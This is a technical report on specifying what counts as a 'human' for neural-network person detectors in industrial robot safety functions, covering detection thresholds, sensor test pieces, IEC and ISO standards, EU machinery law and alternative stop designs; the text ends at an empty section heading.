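# Specifying what counts as a human for learned person detection in industrial safety functions

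## What a person-detecting safety function does, and why its target is hard to define

A safety function is any machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. A person-detecting safety function slows or stops a machine when a sensor detects someone close to it. Factories have long protected workers from robots with fences, light barriers (beams across an opening that stop the machine when interrupted) and reduced robot speeds. None of these measures needs to distinguish people from objects. A fence keeps both out, and a light barrier stops the machine whether a worker or a trolley interrupts the beam.

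Cameras combined with neural networks could be more selective. The network, or detector, learns from images in which annotators have marked the people, then reports whether and where a person appears in new images. A robot connected to a good detector could keep working while a vehicle passes and stop only for people. *Discussion of using Machine Learning for Safety Purposes in Human Detection* (2020) compared two detectors in a workplace shared by people and robots, using two camera viewpoints and people in different clothing.

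Machine builders grade safety functions by reliability. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e (the strictest), each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the start-up Sensory Robotics obtained PL d for a robot safety system with 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 660 years of continuous running. Engineers calculate such figures mostly from component failure rates and from how the control system is built and checks itself. A detector adds a danger that this calculation does not capture. Even when every component works, the network may miss a kneeling worker every time the same scene occurs. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it has a fixed cause in the specification, the data or the design.

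### From camera image to halted robot

*A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025) describes a complete detection chain that is small enough to follow from end to end. The laboratory experiment uses one robot arm, one camera facing the space around the arm, and a small computer that runs the detector.

The computer takes a frame from the video, resizes it to 640 by 640 pixels, scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and passes the result to a compact detector called YOLOv8n. The network returns 8,400 candidates, each consisting of 84 numbers. Four of these give the position and size of a box in the image, and the other eighty are scores for eighty kinds of object, including "person". A standard formula turns each score into a value between 0 and 1. The program keeps a candidate as a person only if "person" has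 the highest of the eighty values and that value exceeds a confidence threshold, which the experimenters set at 0.65.

Ordinary programmed logic does the rest, starting by dividing the image into vertical strips. If the box around a person lies in the middle half, the robot stops. If it lies in one of the outer quarters, the robot slows down, with a target of ten seconds per movement instead of five. When the program has found nobody for three seconds, the robot returns to normal speed.

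The learned part of this chain ends with the list of boxes, and an engineer can read and check every rule after that point. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) divides an automated braking system for cars in the same way, into a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller with fixed logic. But the fixed logic depends entirely on the detector's output. In the robot experiment, the rules treat an empty list as an empty workspace, so if the detector misses a person for long enough, the arm will run at full speed while the person is there, and no component will have registered a fault.

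Some designs add a step between the detector and the reaction. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes confirmation logic for a learned sign detector, in which a detection counts only when a minimum number of images in a series contain a hit. This filters out detections that appear in only a single image, but a run of misses can also suppress an object that is really there.

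### Misses, false stops and the threshold

A person-detecting safety function can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the detector does not report a person who is present, and a false stop occurs when the machine stops with no person present. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of persons present in the test data. It means little unless the report states whether persons are counted by frame or by approach. Suppose a worker appears in twenty frames as she walks towards the robot, and the detector misses her in five of them. The miss rate is 25 per cent if counted by frame, but zero if counted by approach, provided that the robot stopped in time.

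Lowering the confidence threshold lets more doubtful candidates through, which reduces misses but adds false stops. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors on street scenes and measured this trade-off for clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, their estimate of the braking distance at 30 km/h. For each detector, they chose the threshold with the fewest misses in this group. Even the best result at these thresholds included 0.48 "ghost detections" (boxes unrelated to any pedestrian) per image. Seven detectors still missed someone at a threshold of 0.01. Street scenes are busier than most production halls, but a robot that stopped for a false detection in every second image would be unusable.

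A threshold found for one network does not carry over to another. Feifel and colleagues found that it varied greatly even between training runs of the same design. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) similarly reports that, to hold misses at 5 per cent, one detector needed a threshold of 0.277 and another needed 0.420. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so the score cannot be treated as a reliable probability.

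The fire detectors also show how a few difficult images can raise the false alarm rate when the miss target is strict. At a 5 per cent miss target, false alarms stayed between 1.2 and 3.0 per cent. At 1 per cent, they rose to about 20 per cent under a rule that ignored small boxes, because some of the hardest images contained only a small, distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, and the threshold had to fall almost to zero to catch them. The same would happen with a person detector if a boot sticking out from behind a pallet counted as a person to be detected, so the choice of threshold depends on the definition of a person.

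Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, counted errors in the robot's decisions instead of in the bounding boxes. They placed simulated, stationary robots in real video of pedestrians filmed from above, and recorded a missed danger whenever someone was closer than a set limit and the decision rule's output was "proceed". With a limit of half a metre and the most accurate of their three methods for locating people, the rule missed 56.7 per cent of the dangerous moments in one scene and 77.5 per cent in another. In both scenes, most of the misses involved people for whom the system had no position at all. These misses also slightly lowered the count of unnecessary stops, because a pedestrian the detector has not found cannot trigger a stop, so a low rate of false stops does not show that a detector is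 good. The study used a stock detector with no extra training for high viewpoints. In a brief trial on a view from almost directly overhead, it found only 9 per cent of the people, which suggests that such a detector may also miss many people in halls with ceiling-mounted cameras.

### A robot arm among workers and vehicles

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a hall, and this report uses its example throughout. The paper comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, a public research institute in Munich. In the example, a robot arm stands at a fixed place in a production hall and works within a known reach. Trained workers move freely around it and may carry things such as toolboxes. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs), driverless carts that transport goods, cross the same floor.

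The arm must stop for a worker but keep running for a vehicle. Kurzidem and colleagues do not regard a collision between the arm and a vehicle as a safety hazard, and they assume that the vehicles have their own non-AI means of stopping for people. They keep the safety function's output as simple as possible, so it indicates only whether an individual is present in the area.

Three ceiling cameras cover the arm from different angles, so two can compensate if the third is blocked. Each records colour images and depth images, which give the distance to each point. A learned detector searches the images for people and vehicles. A conventional motion detector runs alongside it as a fallback, in case the learned detector misses someone who is half hidden, in an odd pose or unusual in appearance. Vehicles also move, so motion alone is not enough to determine whether the arm should stop.

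The team's top-level requirement, derived from a risk assessment, reads in full: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." They label it SR01 and divide it into sub-goals for mechanical safeguards, software logic and the detector. For the detector they chose PL b, which they translate into fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or fewer than one in about eleven years of continuous running. The measured miss rate was about one in four, and whether it can be reconciled with that target is discussed later.

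The work is part of a project with a second Fraunhofer institute. The project page, Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, describes three zones around the arm. The arm moves at full speed when a person is in the outermost zone, slows when a person enters the middle one, and stops when a person enters the innermost. It does not change speed for vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents the demonstrator as an assistance system that supplements established protective measures such as light barriers.

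The safety function has to recognize humans, and so needs a definition of "human", because it is meant to meet SR01 while letting vehicles pass. A system that stops for any nearby object needs no such definition. The PL d system from Sensory Robotics, for example, measures the space around a robot with 3D time-of-flight sensors, which calculate distance from the travel time of light. According to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), it stops the robot if "someone or something gets too close".

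### A specification made of examples

Kurzidem and colleagues call this difficulty a paradox. Machine learning is particularly useful where nobody can write an exact specification, and their example is "what defines a human?" A programmer who could answer that with rules about pixels would not need a neural network. But verification means comparing what a component does with a statement of what it should do, and without one a tester cannot say which outputs are wrong.

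The problem first came up with cars. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that the safety standard for road vehicles assumes a complete specification against which engineers can check each step of the design. They suggested that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture human categories and people also need examples. They proposed partial specifications where possible. For instance, a rule that pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall lets software reject any taller candidate. This removes some false detections but cannot find a person the network has missed.

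In *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a group drawn largely from the aircraft, rail and car industries, tried to define "pedestrian" using a dictionary. The definition was a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. They replaced the word with "person", looked that up, arrived at "human", and saw no end to the series. They grant that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but it matters more here because the concept, a human, is so far from the data, an array of pixel values. They also note in a footnote that the wheelchair case may show a specification that was simply wrong, a point that deserves more weight. A specification can include wheelchair users in one line, but no such line settles how much of a body must be visible before an image contains a person.

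Kurzidem and colleagues hold that the training data represent the specification where the written text is missing. Delseny and colleagues partly agree. They argue that the dataset is part of the specification and must therefore be as correct, complete and consistent as any written requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) disagrees, stating that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification".

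The two positions concern different purposes of a specification. One is to tell the builder what to build. Training data do this, since different images and labels would produce a different detector. The other is to give the tester something independent to check the detector against. Training data can't do this, because the network has been fitted to them and its agreement with them proves little. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. The network is then checked against data it wasn't fitted to, but test data are still only examples. A thousand pictures of standing workers don't specify whether the detector must detect someone lying under a conveyor, and labels don't include the annotator's reasons for drawing or omitting them.

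Written operating conditions fill part of the gap. They state the range of people, objects, layout, light and other conditions for which the function is designed, and are usually called the operational design domain (ODD). Kurzidem and colleagues sort theirs into environment (light, temperature, dust), dynamic elements (humans, vehicles, things people carry) and scenery (the layout of the hall, its background and whatever may block the view). One entry gives the speed of a "human person" as 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arms and legs. Engineers can use this to calculate that a walking worker covers up to 16 centimetres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. They can also use the full list to plan which scenes to record. But the entry doesn't define "human person".

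Test conditions in current use have the same gap. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from a German testing body, apply to systems that warn the driver of a construction machine. They define such a system as one that can distinguish objects from persons "based on morphology", meaning their shape. The test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, wears everyday clothing, with or without a high-visibility vest and helmet, and stands or kneels. These conditions are clear and a laboratory can reproduce them, but they don't specify how the system should respond to a shorter person or one lying down.

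### Protection, observation and labels

"Human" is hard to define in a requirement partly because the term combines three questions: who must be protected, what the sensor can observe, and what annotators mark.

Who must be protected depends on harm and responsibility, not on the camera. SR01 uses the term "human personnel", and the setting is assumed to have trained workers. A visitor on a factory tour is neither personnel nor a trained worker, but nobody would accept a design that allows the arm to strike the visitor.

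What the sensor can observe depends on optics, position and light. A worker behind a large box is still entitled to protection but is hidden from one camera, and perhaps from all three. Another camera, a barrier or a slower arm might protect this worker, but rewording the definition would not.

Annotations record human decisions about images, and they can differ from both of the other answers. Kurzidem and colleagues had the boxes around persons and vehicles drawn in-house. In the public pedestrian videos that Taiwo and Ekechi used, the annotators had skipped some people near the edges of the image, so the evaluation covers only the people they marked. Later selection can also leave people out. Feifel and colleagues found that the subset of test images most often used to compare pedestrian detectors selects people by visibility and height in pixels, and that in one scene it left out a pedestrian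 standing directly in front of the car. A detector could have missed that pedestrian without changing its published miss rate.

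## What machinery law and sensor standards say about detecting persons

Most sensor standards for machinery do not need to define a person because they require a sensor to respond to any object above a stated size and, if the sensor works by reflected light, above a stated reflectance. Standards committees choose limits that a finger, a hand or a leg will exceed. Boxes and vehicles usually exceed them too, so this approach does not work for a detector that must let vehicles pass. Newer standards and laws only partly solve this problem.

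### Objects above a stated size

IEC 61496, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers light curtains (barriers of parallel light beams), laser scanners and similar equipment. According to the IEC's later specification *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 62998-1, 2019), IEC 61496 deals with objects that represent parts of adult bodies and uses two properties, geometry and reflectivity. Testers check a sensor with a test piece, a standard object that stands in for the body part.

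A light curtain's test piece is an opaque rod. If the beams are close enough that a 30 mm rod always interrupts at least one, any opaque object at least as thick will too. One size of rod therefore covers bare hands, gloved hands and hands holding tools. Laser scanners send out light and measure what returns, so the hardest object to detect is usually small, dark and far away. Larger or brighter objects return more light, but mirrors and reflective strips can disturb the measurement, and testers check bright surfaces as well.

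The American standard for driverless vehicles, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, and the older European standard EN 1525 use the same two test cylinders, one upright and one lying down. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, assume that the upright cylinder represents a lower leg and the other a torso or upper leg, but point out that neither standard is explicit about this. ASTM (2022) likewise matches the cylinders to a standing leg and a torso in its standard set of obstacles for testing such vehicles. The set also includes the flat plate from B56.5, which represents highly reflective obstacles.

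| Test piece | Size | Body part | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 14 mm diameter | Finger | Light curtains |
| Rod | 30 mm diameter | Hand | Light curtains |
| Cylinder | 70 mm diameter | Leg | Laser scanners near the floor |
| Upright cylinder | 70 mm diameter, 400 mm high | Lower leg | Driverless trucks |
| Lying cylinder | 200 mm diameter, 600 mm long | Torso or upper leg | Driverless trucks |

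ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, has replaced EN 1525 and uses the same two cylinders. The current edition is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), and a revision is under way. The test surface must be dark, with a reflectance of 2 to 6 per cent according to *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method Using a Dynamic Test Stand* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021). TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, says that ISO 3691-4 classifies zones partly by whether "personnel detection means" at PL d are active in the direction of travel. Despite that term, a sensor can pass the cylinder tests without distinguishing people from other objects.

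Even with a fixed test piece, the result depends on where the tester puts it. Norcross and colleagues drove vehicle bumpers against both cylinders and measured the force. EN 1525 allows 750 newtons on the lying cylinder and 250 on the upright one. The forces stayed well below these limits when a polycarbonate bumper hit the cylinder head-on. But when the cylinder met the same bumper from the side, within 100 mm of the vehicle, the stop switch did not respond within the load limits of the test rig. Norcross and colleagues recommended that standards also test the switch at different collision angles and speeds.

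The agricultural standard ISO 18497 originally required a machine to reliably detect a barrel-shaped obstacle. In 2024 ISO replaced the 2018 edition with a four-part series. Part 2, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), sets out design principles for "obstacle protection systems" and leaves detailed requirements to standards for particular machines.

### Bodies, body parts and wheelchairs

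IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that IEC 61496 does not, such as radar, combinations of sensors, and sensors that classify objects. It applies to three ways of protecting persons: detecting potentially hazardous objects, detecting "a body, parts of a body and objects associated to parts of a body", and distinguishing these from other objects. The robot arm in the production hall has a task of the third kind.

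A note to the scope adds that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks or infusion stands. IEC thus covers this equipment without changing the meaning of "person", which avoids the difficulty Delseny and colleagues met when their dictionary definition of "pedestrian" excluded wheelchair users. The note mentions only public settings, but factories employ wheelchair users too. It also leaves the builder of the robot arm to decide whether a worker's toolbox, or a long pipe on a worker's shoulder, counts as an associated object.

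The specification defines detection as determining the presence or value of a physical property, and a physical property as something measurable about an object. Being human does not fit this definition, unlike height, speed or reflectance. A note allows classification as one step of detection, which permits the use of a neural network, but it does not state what the network's classes should contain.

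The specification defines "detection capability" as the ability to detect "within the limits of use as specified by the manufacturer", so what counts as a failure depends on the limits the manufacturer sets. If those limits cover only standing and walking adults, a sensor that misses a crawling worker has not lost its detection capability under this definition. The worker is still in danger, so whoever installs the sensor has to compare the limits with what people do in the work area.

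The specification groups objects by role. Persons and hazardous objects are safety-related, objects that matter to the machine's work are automation-related, and other objects in the surroundings may interfere with detection. In the running example, workers are safety-related, while the vehicles fit best as automation-related because a collision with one is not a safety hazard. A companion report, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), sets out object classes and physical properties separately for a mail-delivery robot, a cleaning robot and container-handling equipment in a port.

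An annex on children has tables of body height, chest depth, head width and head length, which are useful for sensors that respond to size. For example, chest depth indicates roughly how far a child lying on their back rises above the floor, and so how low a beam must be. For a neural network, the same figures indicate which body sizes the test data should include, but small adults cannot replace children in that data because children have different proportions and move differently.

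A full International Standard is due to replace the 2019 specification. The draft, listed under its Slovenian title as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), went out for a vote in February 2026. According to the project entry for IEC's *Safety of machinery*, the draft moved to the final-draft stage on 15 May, and the final draft is due in February 2027. The listed changes concern radiation hazards, security, simulation models and the influence of other objects. The scope still covers bodies, body parts and associated objects, and the wheelchair note remains. The draft also makes the specification on algorithms, IEC TS 62998-3, a normative reference, so some or all of its content becomes part of the new standard's requirements.

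### Learned algorithms in IEC TS 62998-3

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the published text of IEC TS 62998-3, divides algorithms into those derived from requirements without machine learning and those derived from training data using machine learning. A threshold belongs to the first category if an engineer derives it from a requirement and programs it directly, and to the second if it comes from training data and forms part of a learned model.

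For the second category, the manufacturer must analyse the algorithm and use training data of "sufficient quality", assured through a data-quality standard such as ISO/IEC 25012. The manufacturer must also verify how the training data influence detection and check that the test methods represent the intended use. Algorithms in the first category must meet functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. For learned algorithms, IEC allows manufacturers to use standards for systems and software engineering instead. This makes the specification usable for neural networks, but it also lets manufacturers follow rules that were not written for safety functions.

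The training data may come from the intended use or from "practical use", meaning real situations. Practical use can be narrower or wider than the intended use. For example, the instructions might forbid reaching under the robot arm, but workers regularly crouch there to pick up dropped screws. Data from practical use would include the crouching workers, while data based on the instructions might not.

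The required tests depend on what an algorithm does. An algorithm that achieves detection needs tests based on the physical properties of all the relevant objects. One that improves dependability, for instance by filtering out objects that would cause unnecessary stops, needs tests both at the limits of the properties of safety-related objects and within those limits. An algorithm can belong to more than one class. A network that separates workers from vehicles does both jobs, so it needs both kinds of test. The specification also forbids filtering that leads to a dangerous failure, which would happen if the network mistook a crouching worker for a vehicle and filtered the worker out.

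The specification gives more guidance on persons than on vehicles. Manufacturers can take the properties of persons from application and product standards, research, field data and risk assessment. According to a note, no application or product standard can be recommended for hazardous objects, automation-related objects or surroundings. So the builder of the robot arm has published values for the reflectance of trousers, but must determine the properties of the vehicles from scratch.

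The duties continue after installation. IEC warns that small changes in objects or surroundings can go unnoticed and still seriously affect detection. The manufacturer must define how to analyse such changes and how to check whether the training data already cover them. The specification does not require a written definition of the class "person", although the quality of training data for that class seems hard to judge without one.

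### Reflectance by performance class

Annex A of IEC TS 62998-3 comes closer to describing a person in measurable terms. It lists the diffuse reflectance, the share of incoming light that a surface scatters back, of skin and clothing in industrial manufacturing. For skin, the range is 5 to 45 per cent at wavelengths from 380 to 550 nanometres, 7 to 65 per cent from 550 to 780, and 20 to 45 per cent in the near infrared up to 1,100. These ranges are the same for all performance classes, A to F, which IEC relates to existing safety grades such as the PL.

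For clothing, the lower limit depends on the class, and the upper limit is 90 per cent throughout. The near-infrared values, which matter for many laser scanners and depth cameras, are listed below.

| Performance class | Minimum for clothed body parts | Minimum for the whole body |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 7% | 9% |
| C | 4% | 7% |
| D to F | 2% | 6% |

The annex bases the limits for classes A to C on a study of the clothing on pedestrian dummies used to test car brakes. The study found reflectances from 4 to 75 per cent, with a median of 58 and a standard deviation of about 16. The class A limit is three standard deviations below the median, or 58 − 3 × 16 = 10 per cent. Class C uses the lowest value found, 4 per cent, and class B uses the average of A and C. The 2 per cent limit for class D comes from the laser scanner part of IEC 61496.

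The whole-body reflectance for class D matches the 6 per cent that B56.5 requires. The annex explains this value by assuming that skin makes up 5 per cent of the body's surface and that the rest is split equally between clothing that reflects 2 per cent and clothing that reflects 10 per cent. If skin reflects 20 per cent, the bottom of its near-infrared range, the weighted average is 0.05 × 20 + 0.475 × 2 + 0.475 × 10 = 6.7 per cent.

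The range of clothing a sensor must handle therefore depends on the risk. For detecting body parts in class A, the manufacturer need not test clothing that reflects less than 10 per cent. Trousers that reflect 4 per cent fall outside that range but inside the range for class C. The data also describe clothes typically worn in public areas, not overalls and protective jackets. The IEC tells manufacturers to use other values where a risk analysis identifies them as relevant, for example for reflective strips or very dark workwear.

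The whole-body values also depend on a claim that the sensor detects whole bodies, and the annex recommends analysing whether the sensor arrangement and algorithms allow the manufacturer to make that claim. In the production hall, a camera may see only a worker's head and shoulders above a vehicle, and an average over skin, shirt and trousers does not describe those parts.

### Why a cylinder cannot test a person detector

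The test pieces work because detecting the most difficult target supports the conclusion that the sensor will also detect easier ones. If a scanner detects a thin, dark cylinder at five metres, it should also detect a thicker or brighter one at the same place. The same inference is not reliable for a neural network, because its output depends on patterns in the whole image and on which patterns were common in training. A network may detect a small person standing at the far end of the hall and miss a larger one kneeling nearby.

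A network trained on people may also correctly ignore a cylinder, since the cylinder isn't a person. In that case, failing the test doesn't reveal a fault. The developers could make the network pass by adding pictures of cylinders to the training data, but this would not make workers safer.

In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture* (2016), Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a network to find the barrel-shaped obstacle in the draft of ISO 18497. Of its detections, 99.9 per cent were correct in row crops and 90.8 per cent in grass mowing, but it did not detect people in the images. The researchers concluded that the barrel could not ensure safe operation when cameras were part of the safety system. They designed the experiment to make this point, and no manufacturer would knowingly sell such a network, but the barrel test alone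 would not have exposed its failure to detect people.

A more realistic dummy helps to the extent that it reproduces the properties the sensor uses. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report that the B56.5 committee considered adding a human-shaped test piece to its existing three. Meltebrink and colleagues started from a commercial dummy of a child aged six or seven, made for testing car brakes. Its original clothes reflected 40 to 60 per cent of near-infrared light, far too much for a demanding test of an unmanned machine, so the team dressed it in black cotton that reflected less than 2 per cent. The change made no significant difference for radar, because clothing has little effect on radar reflections.

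The test stand moves the sensors at up to 2 metres per second and the dummy at up to 2.3. It runs outdoors around the clock for a year, so the tests include weather conditions nobody planned, and they cover rain, dust and low sun far better than a laboratory could. But the stand uses one dummy with one build and one set of clothes. It tested whether fifteen systems, made up of scanners, radars, ultrasonic sensors and depth-measuring cameras, detected an object. A network that has to recognise people may treat the dummy differently from a living child, and even a perfect score would not show that it detects a worker bending over a toolbox.

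Real people therefore have to replace the cylinder as the main test of recognition, in varied postures, clothing, positions and degrees of occlusion. Dummies can replace them where a test would endanger someone. The tests also need vehicles, boxes and other objects the detector should ignore; otherwise, a detector that reports a person in every image would pass. For example, ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from a project on the regulation of agricultural robots, has testers record whether the target in each trial was a human or an obstacle, the distance, angle, lighting and occlusion, and whether the system detected it. They then report detection rates for each scenario as well as overall, so that readers can see a poor result under heavy occlusion even when the average is good.

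Physical test objects can still be useful for checking the camera. In *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, Ingibergsson, Kraft and Pagh Schultz (2017) treat an overexposed image as a hazard because it can lead to missed humans, and derive the safety goal that the exposure must be usable for the algorithms. A fixed target in the camera's view could help check exposure, focus and dirt on the lens without a definition of a person.

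### European law in December 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. Both define an exposed person as anyone who is wholly or partly in a danger zone, so a visitor counts as much as a trained worker, and an arm inside the zone is enough. This definition is clearer than the sensor standards about who must be protected, but it does not specify how much of the arm must be visible to a camera.

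Under the Regulation, manufacturers cannot themselves certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". They must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It is unclear whether a detector that is trained once and then frozen counts as "self-evolving". The term could cover any system that learned from data during development, or only one that keeps changing in use. A builder should settle this with a notified body early, because the answer determines the route to market.

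For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. A definition of the detected class would fit here, but the Regulation does not explicitly require one.

The EU's AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk AI in products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the amended timetable moves them to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers negotiating the amendment also sought to move machinery from the Act's direct requirements to rules under the Machinery Regulation, so builders need to check which law contains a given duty.

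The Act comes closer than the Machinery Regulation to requiring a class definition. Developers must formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and the technical documentation must describe labelling procedures where relevant. A developer would struggle to meet these duties without writing down what the label "person" means. But the Act does not prescribe a definition, and a developer could thoroughly document a poor one.

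### Functional safety guidance for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in functional safety. It is a technical report that gives guidance, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how far existing methods can deal with it. Existing functional safety standards can handle AI in the first of its three technology classes. AI in the second class needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A deep network for detecting people does not fit the first class. Placing it in the second means stating which properties it needs and how to demonstrate them, which is difficult while the meaning of "person" remains open. The report discusses vague specifications as a source of risk but does not define any particular object class.

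ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Kurzidem and colleagues call it the most promising upcoming standard but note that it is not yet usable. They find that the documents already published mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models, ways to reduce errors or safety metrics. The car industry has gone further with ISO/PAS 8800, but that document covers road vehicles.

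While TS 22440 remains a draft, no one can claim conformity with it. Its drafts also do not define what counts as a worker in a particular hall, so the builder of the robot arm has to propose a definition and provide evidence that the detector meets it. Any notified body involved has to judge both case by case.

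## Deciding how far safety should depend on recognising people

Before defining a human, the builder of the robot arm has to decide how much safety will depend on the definition. There are three basic designs. An any-object stop halts the arm whenever anything enters the zone around it. A person stop halts the arm only when the detector recognises a person. An exemption design halts the arm for everything except objects it recognises as harmless, which in the production hall are the automated vehicles.

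### The same errors under each design

The table shows how the arm reacts when something unfamiliar enters the zone, such as a new cleaning machine, and when the detector makes a mistake about a worker or a vehicle.

| Event in the zone | Any-object stop | Person stop | Exemption design |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar object enters | Arm stops | Arm keeps running | Arm stops |
| The detector fails to find a worker | Arm stops | Arm keeps running (dangerous) | Arm stops |
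| The detector takes a worker for a vehicle | Arm stops | Arm keeps running (dangerous) | Arm keeps running (dangerous) |
| The detector takes a vehicle for a person | Arm stops, as for any vehicle | False stop | False stop |
| The detector recognises a vehicle correctly | Arm stops | Arm keeps running | Arm keeps running |

Under a person stop, the arm runs unless the detector finds someone, so every failure to recognise a worker is dangerous. Under the exemption design, the arm stops whenever a conventional sensor detects something, unless the detector identifies it as a vehicle. The arm therefore still stops for a worker in a posture missing from the network's training data, because the detector does not identify the worker as a vehicle.

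The person stop ignores the cleaning machine, which is an advantage only when nobody is sitting on it. A technician carrying a large sheet of insulation, with only their boots showing, may also look like an unfamiliar object. In both cases, the arm keeps running if the network does not recognise the person.

The any-object stop makes no recognition errors, although it can still miss something that is too small, hidden or outside the sensor's range. Its main drawback is lost production. If twenty vehicles an hour crossed the zone and each stopped the arm for 15 seconds, the arm would stand still for five minutes an hour, about 8 per cent of the time.

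### Sensors and systems that react to any object

Recently certified 3D sensors make the any-object stop more practical. Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026) reports that Sonair's ADAR One sensor is certified up to PL d. The Robot Report gives its rate of dangerous failures as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, close to the figure for Sensory Robotics' system. Sonair lists a range of up to 4 metres, a field of view of 180 by 180 degrees and a response time of 112 milliseconds. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 18 centimetres in that time, before the arm begins to brake.

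Sonair's sensor appears to detect objects without telling people apart from them, although the company advertises that it can "detect humans and obstacles". According to Vision Systems Design's *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance*, it emits sound and detects the reflections from nearby objects. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* adds that the assessment used IEC 61496, the standard that describes body parts by geometry and reflectivity. The Sensory Robotics system also reacts to any object. The PL d ratings of these products are therefore no evidence that a neural network can recognise a worker at PL d. A builder who needs a separate signal for people should check whether the manual lists it as a safety function.

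These sensors cover more space than the laser scanners on most mobile robots, which detect objects in a single horizontal plane and so can miss someone leaning over a table above it. Knut Sandven, chief executive of Sonair, which sells a competing product, told The Robot Report that such scanners do their job but are not the best tool for confirming that a robot's whole working space is clear.

*Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* describes a 2024 experiment in which two devices projected curtains of laser light that followed the movements of four robots, so people could come closer than a fixed zone would allow. Any object that crossed a curtain stopped the robot, which resumed when the object had gone. Measured times to a full stop were 374 and 475 milliseconds, including about 300 for the arm itself to stop.

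An any-object stop can also use a neural network. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a soldering cell on a motor production line in South Korea. They all work for Neuromeka, the robot maker that built the cell. A laser sensor measures the surroundings, and a program sorts its readings into 5-centimetre cubes. Ten times a second, a network estimates which parts of the space external objects occupy, including parts the sensor cannot measure directly. The robot stops if these objects fill more than 0.1 per cent of the stop zone, and runs at 70 per cent of normal speed if they exceed that share only in the surrounding slow-down zone.

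The network has no class for people. In its simulated training scenes, moving boxes of random size represented workers and other obstacles. The design therefore needs a size limit instead of a definition of a human, and that limit should be set as carefully as a definition would be. In a stop zone of four cubic metres, for example, a limit of 0.1 per cent of the volume would be 32 cubes, and a single hand might fill fewer.

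The cell produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence. To estimate how much time its safety stops added, Kim and colleagues replayed sensor recordings from the production of ten motors with workers nearby. Their method added 9 per cent to production time, compared with 23 per cent for a simpler rule that stopped the robot for any reading within 20 centimetres of the table. The simpler rule always stopped the robot, while theirs sometimes only slowed it, so the network does not account for the whole difference. The comparison measured only lost time, so it does not show how often either method would miss a person. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and do not present it as a certified safety system.

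Even this cell relies on an assumption about where workers' heads will be. In the slow-down zone, the faster arm can reach 0.295 joules of kinetic energy. That is below the limit Kim and colleagues use for a hand (0.49 joules) but well above their limit for a face (0.11 joules). They consider contact with the face unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below head height. But a worker who bends over the table brings their head into that range. Reducing the arm's speed from 70 to 43 per cent of normal would lower the energy to about 0.11 joules and make the assumption unnecessary.

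### Systems that look for people

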